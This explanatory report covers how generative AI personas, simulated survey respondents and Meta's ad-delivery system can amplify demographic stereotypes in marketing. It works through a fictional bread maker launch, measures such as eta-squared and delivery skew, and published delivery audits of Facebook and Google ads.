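# Stereotype amplification when generative AI is used for audience and product decisions

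## How AI enters marketing decisions, and how stereotype amplification is measured

Generative AI models produce text or images in response to written requests. Companies use them to describe likely buyers, stand in for survey respondents, and write and illustrate advertisements. Ad platforms such as Meta's Facebook and Instagram use another kind of model, which predicts how each user will respond, to choose who sees which ad. All of these systems learn from records of what people have written, photographed, clicked and bought. Those records contain real differences between groups, such as men and women or the young and the old, which a system may reproduce, understate or exaggerate. Stereotype amplification occurs when a system exaggerates them, treating group membership as more informative, or a group pattern as stronger, than a stated benchmark shows it to be.

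The concern predates generative AI and first centred on ads for housing, jobs and credit, where US law forbids discrimination. Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) describes how the company restricted advertisers' choice of audiences for such ads under a 2019 settlement with civil rights organisations. It also notes that, around the same time, outside researchers began to report that the platform's algorithms might steer an ad towards certain groups even when the advertiser had chosen an extremely broad audience. Generative models extend the concern to ordinary products and to decisions that companies make long before an ad runs.

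### One product launch in five steps

In this example, a fictional kitchenware company is about to launch a bread maker. Its figures are also invented, but the tools are real.

The marketing team begins by asking a language model who will buy the bread maker. The model describes a persona, a fictional customer such as Sarah, 36, who has two children and never enough time. Because a persona is one person, it has one sex, one age and one kind of household, however mixed the real customers are. If women make up 60% of the people who buy bread makers, a woman is the best single guess. A model that returns that guess ten times will describe ten women, while a representative sample of ten buyers would include about four men. This can happen without any prejudice in the model if it gives the most likely answer every time.

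Next the team wants to know whether people like the product. A proper survey is slow and expensive, so the team uses simulated customers, which are created by telling a language model to answer as a person with given characteristics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, describe product teams using simulated customers to decide which features to build, and marketers using them to test messages and estimate demand in each segment. In their tests, the prompt listed characteristics such as age, sex, education and political views, and told the model to predict the person's answer from that profile alone. A real 36-year-old mother might rate a bread maker highly because her son has an allergy, or poorly because her last one broke, but the prompt for a simulated mother includes no such details. Any difference between simulated customers must therefore come from the demographic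 details or from chance variation in the model's output. Chen and colleagues found that demographic details influenced the models' answers more than they influence real people's.

The third step is writing the copy, the words of the ad. The team gives Sarah's description to a model and gets back a line about fresh bread before the school run. For a male persona, the line is about the machine's fifteen programmes and precise temperature control. This is personalisation, which means changing a message or offer to suit the group or person expected to see it. It relies on an assumption about which benefit matters to whom, and the company may have no evidence that men and women want different things from a bread maker. Some platforms personalise copy themselves. Swipe Insight's *Meta launches Advantage+ feature to tailor ad copy variations to personas* (2025) describes a Meta tool that infers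 personas from an advertiser's account and past ads, then writes a headline and main text for each. Meta uses these personas only for the wording, not to pick the audience.

The next step is generating pictures. An image model prompted with "person using a bread maker at home" has to depict someone, and the person it depicts is a visible demographic assumption. The advertiser can then add a less visible one. According to Meta's *2026 Out-Of-Cycle Changes* (2026), advertisers have been able since 19 October 2026 to attach an age and gender to a whole ad or to a single image or video within it. The setting is off by default. *Meta offers creative targeting for ads* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays Meta's examples: a bank might mark retirement-planning videos for people aged 50 to 65, and a clothes shop might mark pictures of women's sweaters for women. The sweater label follows from the cut of the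 garment, but nothing about a bread maker justifies a gender label. If the team marks the picture of a woman as best suited to women, it turns the first step's guess into a targeting instruction. Hutchinson also points to people buying gifts. In December a man may be looking for a present for his wife, and the label makes him less likely to see the ad.

Finally, the team hands everything to a platform. Meta's automated campaigns need only an objective, a budget, a country and a set of assets (images, videos and text) from the advertiser (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). Meta's system then decides who sees which version, where, and at what price. *Meta announces 'end-to-end' suite of AI advertising and marketing tools* (Hale, 2026) reported in June 2026 that advertisers would need to give only context and guidance. The assumption at this step is a prediction about each user, based on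 what that user and others have done before.

By now the launch has a persona, an encouraging survey, some copy and a set of pictures, all consistent with one another. That consistency is weak evidence, because all four may come from one guess about Sarah, and the same kind of model produced both the guess and the survey that seems to confirm it.

### Targeting, delivery and the auction

Advertising people distinguish between targeting and delivery. In targeting, the advertiser chooses who may see an ad. In delivery, the platform's algorithm decides which of those people do see it. If the bread maker company targets all adults in Britain, tens of millions of people are eligible, but a modest budget will reach only a small fraction of them, and the algorithm chooses which ones. Delivery skew is a gap between the demographic make-up of the people eligible for an ad and that of the people who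 saw it.

Platforms now make more of the decisions about who sees an ad. Meta's *Advantage+ audience*, a developer page updated in June 2026, explains that automated audience selection is on by default when an advertiser leaves the age, gender and interest settings alone or allows Meta to relax them. The automation does not change the advertiser's settings for location, language, minimum age and people to exclude. The advertiser cannot set a maximum age, and can set the minimum only between 18 and 25. Rijo describes the advertiser's other entries as suggestions. If a team enters "women, 30 to 45" with the automation running, the ad may still reach people who are older, younger or male. Advertisers can switch the automation off, and Meta has separate, stricter rules for housing, job and credit ads.

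Delivery runs through an auction, and a new auction takes place each time a space for an ad comes up on somebody's screen. The platform gathers the ads for which that person is eligible, gives each a score, and shows the one with the highest. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give Meta's formula for the score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

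The bid is the amount the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a sale. The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the person seeing the ad will take that action. Multiplying the bid by this rate gives the expected value of showing the ad to that person once. The quality score reflects the ad itself, including how often people hide it and whether its language looks sensational.

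Suppose the bid for a bread maker ad is $20 per sale and its quality score is worth 2 cents. If the platform estimates a 1% chance that one user will buy, the ad scores 20 + 2 = 22 cents. If it estimates a 0.8% chance for another user, the ad scores 16 + 2 = 18 cents. If the strongest rival ad is worth 20 cents in both auctions, only the first user sees the bread maker ad, although the two estimates differ by just a fifth. Rival ads vary from one auction to the next, so the pattern over thousands of auctions will be milder. Still, if the first user is typical of the women in the eligible audience and the second of the men, the ad will reach a larger share of women than the difference in interest alone would suggest, even if both predictions are correct.

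Nobody disputes that Meta's machine learning produces the estimated action rate and the quality score, but control of the bid is less clear. Meta describes the bid as the amount the advertiser is willing to pay. Imana and colleagues count all three parts as under the control of Meta's machine learning, because advertisers generally set a budget and the platform bids for each user on their behalf without reporting the individual bids. Meta's technical pages are consistent with both descriptions. According to Meta's *Bidding Overview*, an advertiser can name a bid amount and a bidding strategy, from which Meta calculates an "effective bid". But of the four strategies that Rijo lists for Meta's automated budgets, Meta recommends lowest cost with no cap, under which the advertiser names no price for a sale. Meta also adjusts the total value as a campaign runs so that the budget does not run out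 in a few days. Meta's *A new system to help ensure ads are delivered fairly* (2023) calls this adjustment pacing. In practice, then, an advertiser can set limits on the bid, but the platform controls most of the fine detail.

The advertiser also controls the campaign's goal and the creative (the ad's text, image or video), and both can change the audience without any mention of a group. Meta uses the goal to decide who gets the ad, so a campaign that asks for sales goes to predicted buyers, while one that asks for reach goes to as many people as possible. In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out that groups may differ in how readily they take a given action, so the choice of goal alone can skew delivery. They also note that if one group responds more to a certain image, the platform's algorithm may learn the association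 and show that image mostly to that group. The woman in the bread maker picture can therefore affect who sees it even if the team never labels the picture.

Outside conditions can also skew ad delivery. More men than women may be online while the campaign runs, or rival advertisers may be paying more to reach women. Measuring a skew is therefore not enough to establish its cause.

### Stereotypes, base rates and benchmarks

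A stereotype is a general belief that ties a trait to a group, such as "women do the baking", and that people apply to the group's individual members. A base rate is the real frequency of a trait or behaviour in a group, such as the 60% of bread maker buyers who are women. A stereotype can be based on a true base rate and still mislead, since 40% of bread maker buyers are men.

Measuring amplification requires a baseline. Suppose that 90% of the ads an image model generates for the bread maker show a woman. Whether this is amplification depends on what the figure is compared with, and there are at least four candidates. The invented shares below show how much the answer changes with the choice of baseline.

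| Benchmark | Share of women | Gap to ads with 90% women |
|---|---|---|
| Adult population | 50% | 40 points |
| Actual buyers of bread makers | 60% | 30 points |
| Ads for similar products made by people | 80% | 10 points |
| Pictures of bread-making in the model's training data | 85% | 5 points |

The company that built the image model could truthfully say that its product adds very little to the pattern in its data. The kitchenware company's sales director could also truthfully say that the ads badly misrepresent the customers. A creative agency that lost the account might point out that its own old ads showed women 80% of the time and that the model's ads are somewhat worse. A critic concerned with how the media portray women might consider sales records irrelevant and compare the ads with the population instead. All four can have their arithmetic right and still disagree about what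 the ads ought to resemble, which measurement can't settle.

Some benchmarks are also easier to get than others. Companies seldom publish the training data behind commercial image models, so most outsiders can't compare a model's output with it. Sales records exist only for products already on the market, and they show who bought after companies had aimed their ads at particular groups. For a new kind of product, the team has to use the records of a similar one.

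Research on ad delivery has mostly avoided these choices by using the eligible audience as its benchmark. In *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that a baseline could come from a wider population, a legal mandate or a voluntary commitment. They chose the eligible audience partly because the platform's ranking algorithms don't influence it. They also had to decide how to count people, because some use Facebook far more than others. They weight each eligible person by the number of ads that person sees, and Imana and colleagues give the period as the preceding thirty days. If women are half of the eligible accounts but see 60% of the ads, the benchmark is 60% women. Meta's Variance Reduction System, designed to bring the audience of certain ads closer to the eligible make-up,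 uses this benchmark. For job ads, Imana and colleagues measured against a narrower group, the targeted users who were both qualified for the job and available on the platform.

For ordinary products, the weakness of an eligible-audience benchmark is that it takes the targeting as given. If the bread maker company switches off the automation and targets only women, both the eligible audience and the people who see the ad are 100% women, so the delivery skew is zero. The calculation excludes every man who might have bought the machine.

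### Measuring the gap between two shares

The simplest way to measure amplification is to subtract a group's share of buyers from the share of generated ads that show that group. If 60% of buyers are women and 90% of generated ads show women, the gap is 30 percentage points. This measure is easy to compute and explain, but it needs careful interpretation.

Women's share rises by half, from 60% of buyers to 90% in the ads, while men's share falls by three quarters, from 40% to 10%. The ratio of women to men goes from 1.5 to 1 among buyers to 9 to 1 in the ads. Someone writing a press release and someone writing a complaint could choose different figures for the same gap, so it helps to state both shares in full.

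Small batches of generated images can show gaps by chance. If an image model drew women 60% of the time, a batch of ten ads would still contain nine or ten women roughly one time in twenty. A batch of twenty would contain eighteen or more women only about one time in 270. Counting the women in a handful of images therefore gives only weak evidence of a model's tendencies.

A headcount also doesn't measure what people are shown doing. Ads in which 60% of the people are women would pass this test even if they showed every woman kneading dough and every man reading the manual.

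The same subtraction works for delivery. If women make up 50% of the eligible benchmark and receive 70% of the impressions, an impression being one showing of an ad to one person, the skew is 20 points. With more than two groups, Timmaraju and colleagues add up the absolute differences between each group's two shares and divide by two. The result is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups for the two distributions to match. For example, if three age groups have eligible shares of 40%, 35% and 25% and delivered shares of 60%, 25% and 15%, the differences are 20, 10 and 10 points, and the skew is again 20 points.

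### Measuring the share of variation explained

Simulated customers call for another measure, because their output is a set of ratings and there are no heads to count. People's ratings of a bread maker differ for all sorts of reasons, and sex may be one of them. The share of variation explained is the fraction of all the differences in people's answers that is due to which group they belong to. Statisticians write it η² (eta squared):

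η² = variation between groups ÷ (variation between groups + variation within groups)

It runs from 0, where knowing someone's group says nothing about their answer, to 1, where it settles the answer completely.

Suppose the company surveys equal numbers of real men and women, who rate the bread maker from 1 to 5. The men average 3.0 and the women 3.4. Within each group the standard deviation, a measure of how far answers typically lie from the group's average, is 1.2. Each group's average is 0.2 from the overall average of 3.2, so the variation between groups is 0.2² = 0.04. The variation within groups is 1.2² = 1.44. That makes η² = 0.04 ÷ (0.04 + 1.44), or about 3%. The women like the machine a little better on average, but knowing a customer's sex barely helps to predict that customer's rating.

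A language model then simulates the same survey. It gets both averages exactly right, but the simulated women all answer much alike, as do the simulated men, so the standard deviation within each group shrinks to 0.3. The variation within groups falls to 0.09, and η² becomes 0.04 ÷ 0.13, about 31%. If the model also doubles the distance between the averages, to 0.8 points, the variation between groups rises to 0.16 and η² reaches 0.16 ÷ 0.25, or 64%. The last column of the table gives the chance that a randomly chosen woman rates the machine higher than a randomly chosen man, assuming ratings follow a bell curve.

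| Survey | Gap between averages | Spread within groups | η² | Woman rates it higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3% | 59% |
| Simulated, gap doubled | 0.8 | 1.2 | 10% | 68% |
| Simulated, spread shrunk | 0.4 | 0.3 | 31% | 83% |
| Simulated, both | 0.8 | 0.3 | 64% | 97% |

η² rises when a model makes the members of a group too alike and also when it exaggerates the difference between groups. In this example the shrunken spread does more damage than the doubled gap. To reach 31% with the real spread of 1.2, the model would have to put the two averages 1.6 points apart, which anyone reading the results would notice. The shrunken spread is much easier to miss. A team that checked only the group averages against a real survey would find a perfect match, and might then drop its campaign for men because hardly any simulated men liked the product as much as the average simulated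 woman did. The gap and the spread are therefore worth reporting alongside η².

Chen and colleagues' stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the η² of real people who answered the same question. In the bread maker example, the index is about 0.28 when only the spread shrinks and about 0.61 when the gap doubles as well. A positive index means that group membership predicts the model's answers better than it predicts real people's answers, which is amplification in the strict sense. η² is calculated from numerical values, so it suits rating scales but not answers with no natural order, such as a choice between three colours. For those, Chen and colleagues use Cramér's V, a standard measure of association between two sets of categories.

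η² has no direction. A model that gave the men 3.4 and the women 3.0 would get the same score as one that had them the right way round, and the company would advertise to the wrong people. Chen and colleagues therefore check separately whether the group that comes out highest in the simulation is also the highest among real respondents.

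## Three explanations for demographic skew in AI marketing

Suppose a bread maker ad reaches mostly women, or simulated female customers like the machine far more than simulated male customers do. Specialists explain such results in three ways. Economists and platforms tend to say that groups want different things and cost different amounts to reach, so neutral rules can have uneven results. Auditors of ad platforms and researchers who test language models point to assumptions built into the systems, which apply learned patterns about a group before they have much data about the person. Companies and researchers who build or validate simulated customers accept that these simulations make mistakes about groups, but argue that the tools are accurate enough for some decisions and that users can measure the mistakes and often correct them.

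### Demand and price

The economists' explanation is the price of advertising, which can produce skew without any prejudice. In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) studied an ad for careers in science and technology that was intended to be gender neutral. Fewer women than men saw it, because many advertisers compete for younger women, which makes them expensive to reach. An algorithm that optimizes only for cost-effective delivery will therefore show the ad to more men.

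In the bread maker auction, the ad scored 22 cents for a typical woman and 18 cents for a typical man. Suppose cosmetics and clothing companies are bidding heavily for women, so that an ad needs 24 cents to win a space on a woman's screen but only 16 cents to win one on a man's. The bread maker ad now goes to men, although women are more interested in it and no rule mentions sex. Price pushes the audience away from the stereotype here, but in the careers case it happened to push toward it, and an observer who saw only the audience figures could easily have blamed the algorithm's predictions about women.

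A second part of the argument concerns interest. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026), a study of a US state agency's advertising, cites Baumann and colleagues' point that when groups respond to an ad at different rates, enforcing equal shares makes the system perform worse even if all its predictions are correct. If one in 100 women who see the bread maker ad buys the machine, and one in 125 men does, 1,000 impressions shown to women produce ten sales on average. An even split produces nine, so the company loses a tenth of its sales and more people see an ad for something they don't want.

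Other advertisers and their customers lose too, since each ad takes a space that another could have filled. Meta raises this point about job ads in its 2023 paper on fairness. If one group is much less interested in a type of work, giving it an equal share of those ads may displace ads for jobs its members would prefer. Meta also distinguishes seeing an ad from having an opportunity. People look for work in many places, so a gap in ads on one platform may exaggerate or hide the gap in the opportunities they find.

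Meta's replies to findings of discrimination have been much narrower than this. In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta had not shown that its job ads were free of prohibited sex discrimination. A Meta spokesperson had earlier pointed to limits on how advertisers can target job ads, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *European human rights body rules Facebook algorithms enable gender discrimination*. Anadolu Agency's *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi* (2026) reports that Meta also argued during the case that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction over it. In October 2025 France's rights watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, found that Facebook's job ads algorithm indirectly discriminated by sex. Meta responded, "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," according to HRD's *Regulator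 rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*.

Meta made a fuller legal defence in Washington, D.C., where the Equal Rights Center, a civil rights organisation, sued it, alleging that it steered ads for for-profit colleges towards Black users. According to the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Meta argued that the plaintiff had not adequately alleged either intentional discrimination or an unjustified disparate impact, meaning a practice that falls more heavily on one group without good reason. Meta also argued that US law protected it as a platform for content posted by others. The judge rejected both arguments and let the case proceed. At that stage a court must treat the allegations as true, so her order doesn't establish how the algorithm behaves.

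None of these replies includes the argument that demand and price explain the skew. Limiting how advertisers target ads doesn't address a complaint about how the ads are delivered. Meta states its position better in its 2023 paper, partly because it concedes more there.

### Assumptions built into the systems

The auditors accept part of the economists' account. Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019) found in *Discrimination through optimization* that an advertiser's budget alone could change the mix of men and women who saw a Facebook ad. But they object that this doesn't explain the skew that remains when the budget and target audience stay the same and only the ad's content changes. In one experiment, they made pictures so transparent that people saw only a blank white square. Delivery still differed according to the hidden picture, so viewers' reactions to the pictures can't have caused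 the difference. They concluded that Facebook's software had probably classified each image and estimated its relevance before users gave any feedback.

A defender of the platform could answer that the software learned its classifications from how people responded to earlier ads, so its estimate is a forecast of demand, which advertisers want before they spend their money. The question then is how accurate the forecast is. A platform may have good reason to expect a picture of a woman kneading dough to interest more women than men, but it may overestimate the difference, or keep applying it to a man who has spent a month looking at bread recipes. Ali and colleagues' evidence of an early forecast doesn't by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

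Meta has been fairly open about whether it uses sex as an input. According to a CNN report carried by the US broadcaster KVIA, the Dutch institute recorded that Meta's Irish subsidiary acknowledged that gender can be part of the algorithm and had not refuted that this can promote stereotyping. In 2023 Meta wrote that including gender in a model of ad relevance might make its predictions more accurate, but would be more sensitive for housing, jobs and credit. It described removing such inputs from the models that deliver those ads in the United States and Canada. A bread maker ad falls outside those categories. Even without the input, some demographic information remains, since Meta expects its summaries of users' behaviour to correlate to some extent with demographics.

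Advertisers may not know this is happening. Brookings' *Equal Rights Center v. Meta is the most important tech case* highlights research in which college ads reached Black and white users unequally even though the advertiser's targeting was neutral. The article's author once worked for the organisation leading the lawsuit.

The case for built-in assumptions is clearest for language models, because the main rival explanation, ad auction prices, largely doesn't apply to them. A simulated woman costs as much to question as a simulated man, and no other company is bidding for her attention. If the gap between simulated men and women is wider than the gap between real ones, as Chen and colleagues often found when they compared groups, auction prices can't be the reason. Giving the model more information about each person doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic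 Users* (Tigre and Souto, 2026) cites work by Peng and colleagues on simulations built from at least 500 earlier answers by each real person. The simulated answers had a correlation of only 0.20 with the real people's answers, where 1 is a perfect match. Peng and colleagues listed stereotyping among the causes of distortion, along with too little variation between individuals.

### Fitness for use

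A product team may only need to know which three of its ten bread maker designs to drop. A simulated panel can be wrong about every individual's opinion and still be useful for that decision, provided its average ratings put the designs in roughly the right order.

Maier, Aslak and colleagues (2025), who work for the data consultancy PyMC Labs and the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive, make this case in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*. They argue that many known faults of simulated panels come from asking a model for a number, and that models do better when they answer in words that software then converts into a rating. With that method, their simulated ratings of personal care products agreed with real people's ratings about 90% as well as two samples of real people agreed with each other. The rankings became much less accurate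 when they left out the demographic details, which suggests that some of what models associate with groups is useful information.

Their standard of comparison, the survey a company would otherwise buy, is also sensible, because real respondents rush, agree too readily and rate products too kindly. A small firm might not otherwise buy a survey at all. Maier and colleagues propose using simulations to screen early ideas and saving human panels for the most promising ones.

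They also advise caution with results for subgroups, because their models followed some patterns by age and income well but did not consistently reproduce patterns by gender, region or ethnicity. The kitchenware company could reasonably use such a panel to compare designs, but couldn't rely on it to decide whether to advertise to men.

Tigre and Souto treat accuracy as something a company must establish for each use. They distinguish between having the wrong people in a panel and getting the wrong answers from the right people. If the bread maker panel contains too many young city dwellers, the team can give their answers less weight. If the model overstates how much young city dwellers want a bread maker, reweighting doesn't fix the error, and the team needs answers from real customers to correct it. Sometimes the right decision is to abandon the panel. Correction can also make results less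 accurate for some groups. In research they cite, adjusting a simulated survey to match the whole population increased its error for women by 58.5%.

Platforms similarly argue that a company can accept an imperfect ad delivery tool if it keeps measuring the errors. In *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*, Austin (2023), Meta's vice president of civil rights, describes how the company's Variance Reduction System rechecks an ad's audience and adjusts delivery throughout a campaign.

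### Where the explanations overlap

The three explanations often concern different stages of a launch. In the bread maker example, there is no auction while the team writes the persona, surveys simulated customers or generates pictures, so competition for women's attention can't directly cause a skew at those stages. Real differences in demand can still affect these stages through the training data. During delivery, demand, price and learned associations act together. Corpus and Koenecke name predicted relevance, competition between advertisers and different rates of engagement as three core causes of delivery skew.

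These causes also interact, which makes it hard to say how much of a skew each one produces. Suppose an accurate forecast would give the bread maker ad a score of 21 cents for a certain man, but a learned association between women and baking reduces it to 18. The error has no effect if the strongest rival ad scores 16 cents, but if the rival scores 20, he no longer sees the bread maker ad. An audit before Christmas, when competition is stronger, could therefore find a much larger skew than one in a quiet month, even if the model hasn't changed.

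### The points in dispute

Some disagreements remain even after each explanation has been matched to the stage it fits best.

1. *Which benchmark is right.* The agency in Corpus and Koenecke's study wanted its ads for small business support to reach men and women equally, in line with the state's population. Women own only 39% of US businesses. An audience that was 39% women would match today's owners and still fail the agency, which was trying to avoid widening the gap. Meta and the US government agreed to use the eligible audience for housing, job and credit ads, although Meta notes that this ignores differences in interest among the people eligible.

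2. *What causes delivery skew.* Economists emphasise prices and auditors emphasise the platform's forecasts, though each side has evidence that the other's cause is real. Meta found the causes hard to separate and designed the Variance Reduction System to act on a gap whatever produced it. This means a platform can reduce a skew without explaining it. An advertiser who wants to know whether to change the picture or raise the budget still needs the explanation.

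3. *Whether generative models exaggerate.* Chen and colleagues' results suggest that they do, while Maier and colleagues find models useful when given demographic details. Both can be right, because a model may rank products well and overstate the differences between groups. The open question is how often models exaggerate, for which groups and by how much.

4. *Whether personalisation pays.* Supporters expect a relevant message to sell more. Critics reply that a message based on a weak group difference may put off everyone it doesn't fit. A fair test would compare personalised ads with a good general ad, and with ads chosen from people's own behaviour. It would also count only extra sales, since some of the women who see an ad would have bought a bread maker without it.

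5. *Whether errors compound.* New responses ought to correct a bad forecast, but only if the platform shows the ad to the people it has misjudged. Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent algorithmic discrimination and real-time algorithmic learning in digital search advertising*, add that outcomes can be uneven simply because an algorithm gets less feedback about smaller groups. Whether such gaps fade or persist depends on how the system gathers new evidence.

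6. *Whether tests before launch are enough.* A team can check its persona, copy and pictures in advance, but it can't observe who will win auctions that haven't happened. Even Meta's correction system has to wait until enough people have seen an ad before it can measure the audience. Simulated panels have a different problem. Tigre and Souto tie each validation to a particular type of question, model version, set of instructions, population and time, so a successful test may not apply to the next launch.

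Better measurement could settle most of these points, but the choice of benchmark is partly a decision about what an ad is for, which more data can't resolve.

### When the generalisation is accurate

Suppose women really are more likely to want the product, the forecast is correct, and the system gives sex no more weight than is warranted. It is still an open moral question whether the system may treat a person differently on that basis.

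One argument for allowing skew that comes from accurate predictions is that preventing it would be unfair in another way. Meta cites research on simpler decision systems showing that, when groups behave differently, equal outcomes require different thresholds for different groups. Two people with the same predicted interest would then be treated differently because one is a man and the other a woman.

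Berty Bannor, a lawyer for the Dutch women's rights organisation behind the complaint against Meta, told Anadolu Agency that using profile information to show people interesting ads can end up sorting them by stereotype, even though it can sound reasonable. She also said that a profile doesn't show whether someone is suited to a job. Her objection would stand even if the system predicted clicks perfectly, because an employer wants a capable electrician, and a click is poor evidence that someone is one.

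People's preferences may also result from past injustice. Meta gives the example that women may express less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models in physics. An accurate system would show them fewer physics jobs, and the shortage of role models would probably continue. Meta accepts that past injustice may have shaped what people want in housing and similar markets, so fixing a model's errors won't necessarily remove the differences that cause concern. Austin cites this history as a reason to act on housing, job and credit ads before the industry reaches a consensus.

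Some apparently moral disputes are about how much weight a generalisation deserves. In the invented survey of real customers, sex barely helped to predict a person's rating of the bread maker. If a system reflected this and also had data showing that a man had been comparing bread makers all week, there would be little reason to consider his sex. Keeping the ad from him because of his sex would then be a factual mistake.

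The cases are harder when sex still improves the forecast after the system has used all its other data, and the stakes then matter. A man loses very little if he never sees a bread maker ad, but a woman who never sees an ad for an apprenticeship may lose a career unless she finds it elsewhere. Meta also asks whether it matters if people stated their preferences or a system predicted them. A woman who tells a platform that she doesn't want engineering jobs has made a choice, but if the platform only predicts that she won't click, she may never learn that she had a choice.

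## Why the same ad reaches different groups: the delivery audits

An advertiser sees only the totals a platform reports, so the kitchenware company can't tell from its own account why a bread maker ad reached mostly women. Outside researchers have the same problem, so they run experiments called delivery audits. They register as ordinary advertisers, buy real ads, change one thing at a time and compare the audiences.

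The audits examine four causes of delivery skew. *Price competition* occurs when rival advertisers pay more to reach one group, so a fixed budget buys more views from the other. *Difference in response* occurs when one group clicks or buys more often after seeing the ad and the platform shifts delivery towards it. *Prior prediction* is the platform's estimate of who will respond, which it makes before anyone has seen the ad. The *advertiser's choices* are the target audience, budget, goal and creative. These choices often act through the other causes, since a small budget makes price matter more and a new picture changes the prediction.

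### Arrest ads and personal names

In *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery*, Sweeney (2013) reports that a Google search for her own name, "Latanya Sweeney", brought up an ad hinting at an arrest record, though she could find no such record. The advertiser, Instant Checkmate, sells public records about people. A search for "Jill Foley" brought up an ad from the same company without the word "arrest", although the company's database did contain an arrest record under that name.

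Sweeney collected 2,184 full names of real people, using first names that earlier studies had found were given mostly to Black babies or mostly to white babies. Online photographs supported the classification for 88% of the Black-identifying names and 96% of the white-identifying ones. In September and October 2012 she searched for each name on Google and on the Reuters news site, where Google supplied the ads. She cleared the browser's stored data each time so that one search couldn't influence the next.

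On Reuters, 60% of Instant Checkmate's ads for Black-identifying names contained the word "arrest", against 48% for white-identifying names. A gap that large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries. On Google, 92% of the company's ads for Black-identifying names suggested an arrest, against 80% for white-identifying names, though the second figure is based on only 66 ads. Some names went against the pattern, such as Dustin, a mostly white name for which 81% of the company's ads on Reuters mentioned an arrest.

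The audit established the pattern but could not explain what caused it. Advertisers gave Google search terms, several versions of an ad and a bid. Instant Checkmate said it had given Google the same text for groups of surnames, regardless of first name. If so, Google's software may have learned which wording drew more clicks for which names, and the prejudice would have come from the people searching. Sweeney raised the possibility that the technology was exposing racial bias in society, but she did not have the click records that could confirm it. Her case differs from the bread maker's because the ad depended on the name in the search, not on who was searching. An employer looking up two applicants could see an arrest ad beside one name and a neutral ad beside the other.

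In a 2015 experiment, Datta and colleagues found that Google accounts with a female profile received fewer ads for high-paying jobs, according to a 2021 audit of job ads by Imana and colleagues. Neither that experiment nor Sweeney's study could separate the platform's role from the behaviour of rival advertisers and users.

### The price of reaching women

Lambrecht and Tucker argue in *Algorithmic Bias* that their science-careers ad reached fewer women because younger women cost more to reach. The Lazaridis Institute, a management institute at a Canadian university, gives the most sought-after age range as 25 to 34. Ali and colleagues add that women in the study clicked on the ad at a higher rate than men. Women's responses, and any accurate prediction of them, should therefore have pushed delivery towards women. The ad still went mostly to men, so whatever caused the skew outweighed women's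 greater interest.

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation by running one ad on Facebook with daily budgets of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, keeping the text, picture and target audience the same. If women are more expensive to reach, an ad with a small budget should lose more of the auctions for them. Men made up over 55% of the audience at the lowest budgets and under 45% at the highest. Their share fell as the budget rose both when the ad targeted all US adults (correlation −0.88, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship) and when it targeted accounts matched to random phone numbers (−0.73).

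This is good evidence that price alone can shift the makeup of an audience by about ten percentage points, although the ads ran in 2019 or earlier and prices change. If the kitchenware company tests its bread maker ad at $5 a day, the trial may reach a larger share of men than the full campaign will, and the team could mistake the difference for a change in demand.

### A paired-ad test, step by step

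Budget tests hold the creative constant, so auditors need a paired-ad test to measure its effect. They run two ads that differ in one respect under the same conditions. Race is harder to measure than gender on Facebook, because the platform reports only gender to advertisers. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) describe a way around this in *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads*, building on earlier work by Ali and colleagues.

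1. *Choose the ads.* The auditors pick two ads that differ in the respect they want to study, and give both the same budget, goal and running time.
2. *Build an audience of known race.* North Carolina's public voter records include each voter's race. The auditors draw 15,000 Black voters from one group of television markets, such as the Raleigh-Durham area, and 15,000 white voters from another, such as the Charlotte area.
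3. *Upload the list.* Meta matches the voters' details to accounts, and the auditors restrict the ads to those people.
4. *Run both ads at the same time.* Both then face the same rival advertisers and the same mix of people online.
5. *Use location to infer race.* Meta reports the region where people saw the ad. Everyone on the list from Raleigh-Durham is Black and everyone from Charlotte is white, so the regional totals are also totals by race. The auditors ignore views in other regions.
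6. *Reverse the list.* They repeat the test with white voters from Raleigh-Durham and Black voters from Charlotte, so that a local peculiarity can't pass for a racial difference.
7. *Compare the ads with each other.* The measure of skew is the difference between the Black share of one ad's audience and the Black share of the other's.

The final comparison is necessary because a balanced list doesn't produce a balanced audience. In their 2025 evaluation of Meta's correction system, Imana and colleagues uploaded lists with equal numbers from each group. The accounts Meta matched to those lists were about 43% Black and 57% white, and 45% male and 55% female. An ad whose audience was 43% Black would look skewed against a 50% benchmark, even though delivery had matched the eligible audience. Uneven matching affects both ads in a pair equally, as do differences in who is online.

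The auditors then check whether the gap could be chance:

Z = (s₁ − s₂) ÷ √[s(1 − s) × (1/n₁ + 1/n₂)]

Here s₁ and s₂ are the Black shares of the two audiences, n₁ and n₂ are their sizes, and s is the Black share of the combined audience. In one test, an ad for DeVry University, a private college, reached an audience that was 52% Black, while an ad for Colorado State University, a public one, reached an audience that was 44% Black. If each ad had reached 2,000 people, Z would be about 5.1, far above the 1.64 that the auditors required. If each had reached only 200, the same gap would give a Z of 1.6 and fail the test. A small company that compares two ads on a small budget will therefore often miss a real skew.

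Location is an imperfect proxy for race. Ali and colleagues found that about 10% of their ads went to people outside the chosen regions, whom they couldn't classify. Kaplan, Gerzon and colleagues (2022), in *Measurement and Analysis of Implied Identity in Ad Delivery Optimization*, reduced that to under 1% by using two whole states, Florida and North Carolina. Voters in both states also report their race when they register.

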